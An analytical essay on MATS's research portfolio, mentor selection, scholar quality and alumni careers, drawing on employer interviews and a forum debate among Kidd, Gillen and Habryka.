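If MATS chose its cohort by how neglected each area is, it would favour the areas with the fewest people. According to a public list of AI safety organisations, about 620 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 490 on governance, policy, forecasting and advocacy. About 22 of the technical staff, less than 4%, were at organisations devoted to agent foundations, value learning or alignment among many agents, compared with about 100 in evaluations and 120 in interpretability. MATS's agency track made up about 12% of the programme a few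 months later, so MATS already gave this neglected area more than its share. The same standard would justify governance's small share of the programme, since many people already worked on governance and related areas.

These numbers are rough. The list gives each organisation a single label, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability, and a third of the technical staff come under "miscellaneous". It also misses many academics.

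How well a mix of research protects against failure depends on which approaches would fail together. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field's main plan, judged by money and people, is to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up AI development. Some researchers think this can't work, because any system capable enough to help would already be dangerous.

Suppose the main plan has a 40% chance of success. Adding an agenda that can succeed only if the plan does leaves the chance that something works at 40%, however promising the agenda looks. Adding an unrelated agenda with only a 10% chance raises it to 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%. A neglected agenda may therefore be poor insurance, since even a new kind of evaluation that nobody is working on could depend on the main plan. Governance may be better insurance, although nearly half the people on the list work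 on it, because it might restrain AI development even if technical research fails.

### What employers asked for

In early 2024, MATS held 31 interviews to find out what kinds of people AI safety needed. Kidd has described the interviewees as lab leads and hiring managers, but they also included funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. MATS sorted technical talent into three types:

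- Connectors link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments and start new lines of research. MATS's examples included Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris.
- Iterators are strong experimenters who advance an agenda by running one study after another, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects.

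The safety teams of large AI companies wanted iterators most, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, because they had more researchers than they could manage. Few organisations wanted connectors. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas and has little need for a second person with a different vision. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few established directions to a large number of speculative ones. MATS concluded that it should weight its intake towards iterators.

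One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Kidd replied that MATS had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organisations. The interviews are therefore good evidence about hiring demand but weak evidence about neglected research, because there may be no organisation working on it to interview.

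Another reader expected diminishing returns, since a hundred people in one area would already have done most of the easy work. One of the report's writers replied that each interviewee's agenda could probably use more than a hundred additional iterators if there were enough managers and money. That suggests the agendas had plenty of work left, but it doesn't show they were the right ones.

John Teichman of MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still strongly preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Teichman also suggested that training people who can set new agendas might help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones, so what employers want may already differ from what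 would help the field most.

AI coding tools are another reason hiring demand could be a poor guide. Interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and said that senior engineers used the tools much better than junior ones, who often accept bad code. A scholar who completes the main programme and a twelve-month extension reaches the job market more than a year after starting. Kidd still told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that iterators would account for most future hiring, although the host said in the introduction that coding agents had begun to change the demand for them. Teichman said that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

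### The mentors MATS stopped supporting

In November 2025, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations and training programmes, even though they multiply what others can do. Much of the discussion that followed was about MATS.

Jeremy Gillen, a former MATS scholar, replied that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because people tend to slip from the right problem to an easier, useless one. He thought MATS had made this mistake. He wrote that it had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors working on the real problems in technical alignment and taken on many working on easy ones.

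In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalls finishing MATS's second cohort believing that language models were unlikely to become dangerous agents without much reinforcement learning, so researchers could safely turn them into very capable helpers. He has since changed his mind and is dismayed that he presented this view to newcomers. Much of today's experimental work will look promising to people who hold that belief, but may not to those who have abandoned it.

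Kidd answered that Gillen was referring to two mentors. Gillen confirmed this and said he knew no details. Kidd thought both did important research, and both had received a lot of support from another fellowship, PIBBSS. One had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. Kidd called the decision tough and said MATS had relied on its selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field, and on feedback from past scholars. He had offered both mentors help with hiring.

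Within hours Gillen added a note to his comment, calling it aggressive and short on argument. He praised MATS as the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered and said it supported good research overall. But he stood by his main point, that Kidd is responsible for doing better than the majority of the field, which Gillen believes is wrong about most of the things he and MATS disagree on. He doesn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. MATS could properly answer him by defending its research choices on their merits, which he said its staff were happy to do.

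Two departures are too few to show that MATS removed nearly everyone who worked on the real problems. The agency track's share was also almost the same in January 2026 as in Winter 2024-25. But Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the track had come to include research on AI sentience, so agent foundations research could have shrunk within it.

Gillen's argument about committees is stronger. Advisors can correct one another's individual mistakes, but advisors from the field are unlikely to correct a mistake that nearly everyone in it shares. It is less clear what MATS should do instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, complained in the same discussion that almost nobody on MATS's staff is a great researcher. If he is right, staff who overruled the committee would often replace a better-informed judgement with a worse one.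 MATS could hire a strong researcher with firm opinions about where the field should go, but its portfolio would depend heavily on whether that person was right.

### Do scholars understand the risk?

Habryka's main complaint about MATS concerned its scholars. Kidd had written under *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS had raised its standards with every cohort for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought the typical scholar had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He wrote that they might be better at machine learning than the early scholars but were worse contributors to the field.

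Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022 but only 4.3% in Summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had also improved. Habryka didn't find the acceptance rate reassuring, because he worried that people were learning to look good to MATS and that more competition made this worse. He guessed that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill.

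Kidd said this guess was basically correct. More and more mentors cared mainly about how well scholars carry out research, not what they know about AI safety strategy, and he considered this "a feature, not a bug". He agreed that scholars spent more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than three years earlier, and that a smaller fraction of them were strong connectors, but he thought the number of strong connectors had generally grown as the programme expanded. He rejected the claim that half the scholars couldn't explain the risk, which didn't match his own experience.

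Neither man had data on what scholars understand, and Kidd's measures don't provide it. The coding test is a poor guide even to mentors' ratings. A clear rise in those ratings would show only that mentors were getting more of what they wanted from scholars, and Habryka objects to what many mentors want.

A participant in both the Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 cohorts partly agreed with each view, and guessed that quality had slipped slightly. The earlier cohort had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. A few scholars in 2025 seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of a cohort's value, the later cohort could have a higher average and still achieve less.

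Kidd also pointed out that most of the technical mentors whom Habryka rates highly seem to care mainly about research ability and think people can learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but he was much more pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about the risk. He also doubted that good researchers necessarily know what matters most for the field. He argued that as long as employers treat MATS as a hiring pipeline, they will push it to produce "line-worker talent" even if the field is short of leaders.

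Teichman's interviews give this argument some support, since the employers who wanted iterators for their current vacancies often expected to value connectors more in future. Kidd also thought mentors might start to care more about strategy as AI replaced some of iterators' work.

### Shallow projects

Another MATS mentor made a different criticism in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. This mentor doubted that concern about existential risk was the key quality in a technical researcher, and preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works. Few MATS scholars seemed to the mentor to have that drive, and a large majority of the projects at the latest poster session looked shallow. The mentor had only skimmed the posters and acknowledged that scholars can hardly complete deep scientific work in three months, but saw few projects even heading in that direction.

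The mentor blamed career incentives. Even if a mentor wants scholars to spend the programme thinking, the scholars' careers benefit most from a project that others can easily judge. The mentor had spent most of a 2017 internship thinking about AI safety, which produced a few blog posts and, the mentor believed, helped lead to deeper thinking afterwards. For their most recent MATS stream, the mentor had chosen scholars who would be happy to work the same way, but didn't yet know how it would turn out.

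Kidd responded to a related worry, that competition for extension funding leaves scholars little time for strategy. He said the pressure might not be that great, because MATS had accepted 75% of all scholars in the previous cohort for the six-month extension. Employers may also weaken the incentive to publish, since they told MATS Research that an endorsement from a trusted colleague was much richer evidence than publications. A scholar with no paper but a mentor's strong recommendation may be in a better position than the critic feared. However, some employers found three-month projects too short to show who can work independently, and that ability is much of what a scholar left alone to think would need to prove.

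MATS had already accepted part of this criticism. In its 2024 report, it recommended treating the programme as a residency for connectors instead of a bootcamp, and warned that judging connectors on short-term output would do them a disservice. But MATS can offer such a residency only if it has mentors who want to supervise connectors' work. One applicant with no technical background wrote in the 2025 discussion that most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses, and that it was incredibly hard to find one who would make room for simply thinking about intelligence.

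The poster session is weak evidence of how many scholars do deep work, since someone who has spent three months thinking may have little to put on a poster. The applicant's experience is only one case, but it suggests that mentor selection may matter as much as career incentives, because scholars can't choose a slow, conceptual project if no stream offers one.

### Training people for AI companies

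Ordinary startups learn from the market whether their work is useful. Another commenter argued that AI safety non-profits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and the San Francisco Bay Area's prestige hierarchy, all of which can push them towards work that AI companies want. A sceptic could say that MATS mainly recruits and trains machine-learning talent for those companies. The commenter asked why, if so, scarce charitable money should be spent on making hiring easier for firms that already have vast resources.

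Kidd agreed that a field can easily concentrate too much on its most prominent agendas, especially when well-paid company researchers and non-profit funders are closely connected. He cited MATS's diversity picks, its choice of advisors who think differently, and its conflict-of-interest rules, which he said cover colleagues, romantic partners and frequent collaborators. He expected further growth to reduce the problem. These measures can broaden scholars' research at MATS, but they don't determine where scholars work afterwards, and the question about charitable money remains open.

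Alumni careers offer a more direct test. By Kidd's estimates in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety. Some 27% of those, or 22% of all alumni, work at for-profit companies. These include startups, so the share doing safety work at the largest AI companies is probably lower. Another 2% or so of alumni work on making AI more capable at frontier companies, the firms that build the most advanced models. If these figures are right, most alumni don't go to AI companies.

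The sceptic still has a case. The 2% excludes capabilities work at other companies, and some alumni at non-profits may work on problems that AI companies want solved. The question about money also remains. If future scholars choose similar jobs, an average of about $9,000 of the $40,800 Kidd seeks from donors for each additional scholar will help train people for safety work at for-profit companies.

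Whether this is a loss depends on what safety staff achieve there. Kidd thinks Anthropic's safety work has some value and would like more people to do it. Habryka believes the companies have pressured many safety researchers to understate the risks.

Another commenter, who had helped recruit people to AI safety between 2018 and 2020, would have been very alarmed by the figure on for-profit companies. The participant whose mind the commenter had most obviously changed became interested in AI safety, quit their job and went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd replied that very few MATS alumni work at OpenAI, but accepted that companies alumni join now might lose the field's trust later.

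High job placement can't show that MATS chose the right research. If almost everyone in AI safety worked on an approach that was bound to fail, most of the jobs would be in that approach, and a programme that trained people for it would have an excellent placement record. A programme that trained people for a better approach that nobody was hiring for yet would have a worse record. Placement is also a poor measure of how much MATS helped. In 2024 MATS wrote that it was more reliable to select applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there", and many such people might have found work in the field without MATS.

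The roughly 10% of alumni who have founded something are a partial exception, because they didn't need to find an employer hiring for the work they wanted to do. But most of them probably had to persuade a funder. Kidd doesn't claim much credit for them, because he expects most already wanted to found something when they came to MATS.
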